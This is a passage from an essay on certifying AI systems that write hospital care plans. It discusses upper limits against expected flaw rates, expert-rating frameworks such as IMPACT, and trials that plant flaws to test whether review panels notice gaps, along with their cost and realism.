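However, an upper limit isn't a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. Suppose hundreds of past projects show that a consultant's plans have a serious flaw 5% of the time. A hospital that rejected the AI system because its upper limit of 10% is higher would be treating a lack of evidence as evidence of bad work.

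A hospital that began by treating every flaw rate as equally likely would estimate the system's rate at 1/32, or about 3%, after 30 clean plans. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives about half that. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known, such as how similar systems have performed. The hospital should still publish the upper limit on a certificate, because strangers have to trust the number, but it shouldn't mistake that limit for the expected rate.

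### What current guidance asks of raters

Guidance for expert raters has concentrated on what they should rate. For example, *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging AI advice in intensive care. Its headings are integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness, and each covers several narrower items. The team developed it with 58 panelists from 12 countries and regions, 36 of them from Taiwan.

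Forty-two panelists voted on 24 candidate items and kept the 21 that at least 30 of them judged "necessary." Accuracy of content was the only unanimous choice. The panel also kept "correct clinical reasoning" and an item on whether the AI anticipates how a patient might deteriorate.

Yeh and colleagues dropped "alternative options" (27 votes), "mechanistic understanding" (28) and "next-step planning" (29), which all fell short of the 30 votes needed. They explain that these items overlapped with ones they kept and that shorter forms are easier to use. But failing to consider an alternative is one of the main kinds of missing reasoning, and the final list gives raters no separate place to record it.

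The vote established content validity, meaning that suitable people agree the items are worth rating. In a separate study, eight clinicians using a detailed scoring system based on the framework agreed well (intraclass correlation of 0.84). Neither result shows that raters would notice a gap. Yeh and colleagues say they haven't yet linked the scores to patient outcomes but plan to do that next.

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for studies of language models, DECIDE-AI for early clinical trials of AI decision support, and CHART for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Like CONSORT, they help readers judge a study, but researchers can fully disclose how a panel worked without knowing what it missed.

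*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* is a fair example of careful practice. Three senior clinicians, with 10 to 30 years' experience, rated AI answers blind. One of their five scales, from 1 to 7, covered the quality and comprehensiveness of clinical reasoning. They first discussed two practice cases to interpret the scales consistently. Planting a gap in a few practice cases would have taken little effort and shown whether the clinicians noticed it.

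Some doctors already want to certify medical AI systems, not only rate them. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) proposed this in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*, published in *The Lancet*.

### Whether the trial asks too much

The proposed trial would take about 2,000 hours of experts' time, assuming 110 plans in two versions, five reviewers for each version and 109 minutes per review, as in GDPval. Keeping the share of flawed plans realistically low would take more time. The trial would make no sense for a hospital with one plan, which should just have the plan reviewed. But for a system that writes 4,000 plans a year, reviewing each plan once would take about 7,300 hours a year.

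The certifier wouldn't need to repeat the whole trial after a model update, because the trial measures the panel, not the model. The panel could review 67 new plans in about 600 hours. The certifier would need to repeat the seeded part only if the new model seemed to make different kinds of mistakes or the panel's members changed.

A better objection is that planted flaws are artificial. *SoundnessBench* (2026) replaced the datasets and measures in 100 good research proposals with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but the model was still too lenient towards proposals with subtler flaws that had not been planted. A panel could likewise catch crude planted flaws and still miss real ones.

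Awkward writing can also reveal a planted flaw. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used AI to insert contradictions into conference papers and asked people to check 50 of them. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. A reviewer might notice the poor fit and look for a reason.

Even well-made flaws may not predict performance on real documents. Fox and colleagues' best-explained detector caught 25% of the constructed notes with omissions and 52% of those written by commercial products, but its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 22%. The detection rate from a seeded trial is therefore an estimate for the kind of flaw that was seeded, and the limits in the table are only as reliable as that estimate.

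If planted flaws tend to be easier to catch than real ones, catching them is only a minimum test, though a panel that misses them has clearly failed. The researchers can make the test more realistic by collecting plans that really did fail. For example, they could show a new panel an unedited plan that left a pharmacy with an out-of-date allergy list, alongside plans that worked.

Defenders of AI systems may still feel that this is unfair, since human professionals get their licences on weaker evidence. A consultant can advise a hospital without anyone first planting flaws in 110 plans. They have a point. If consultants' plans turn out to have more serious gaps than the AI system's, refusing to use the system could harm patients, so the trial should include human plans.

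But clients can still read the plans of a licensed doctor, who trains under supervision, works with colleagues who can question her, and has to answer for her mistakes. With a certificate for an AI system, people would stop reading its plans. The hospital could instead copy more of what a licence involves by letting the system write plans under full review, recording every gap that reviewers or technicians find, and gradually reducing the review for the kinds of step where the record is good.
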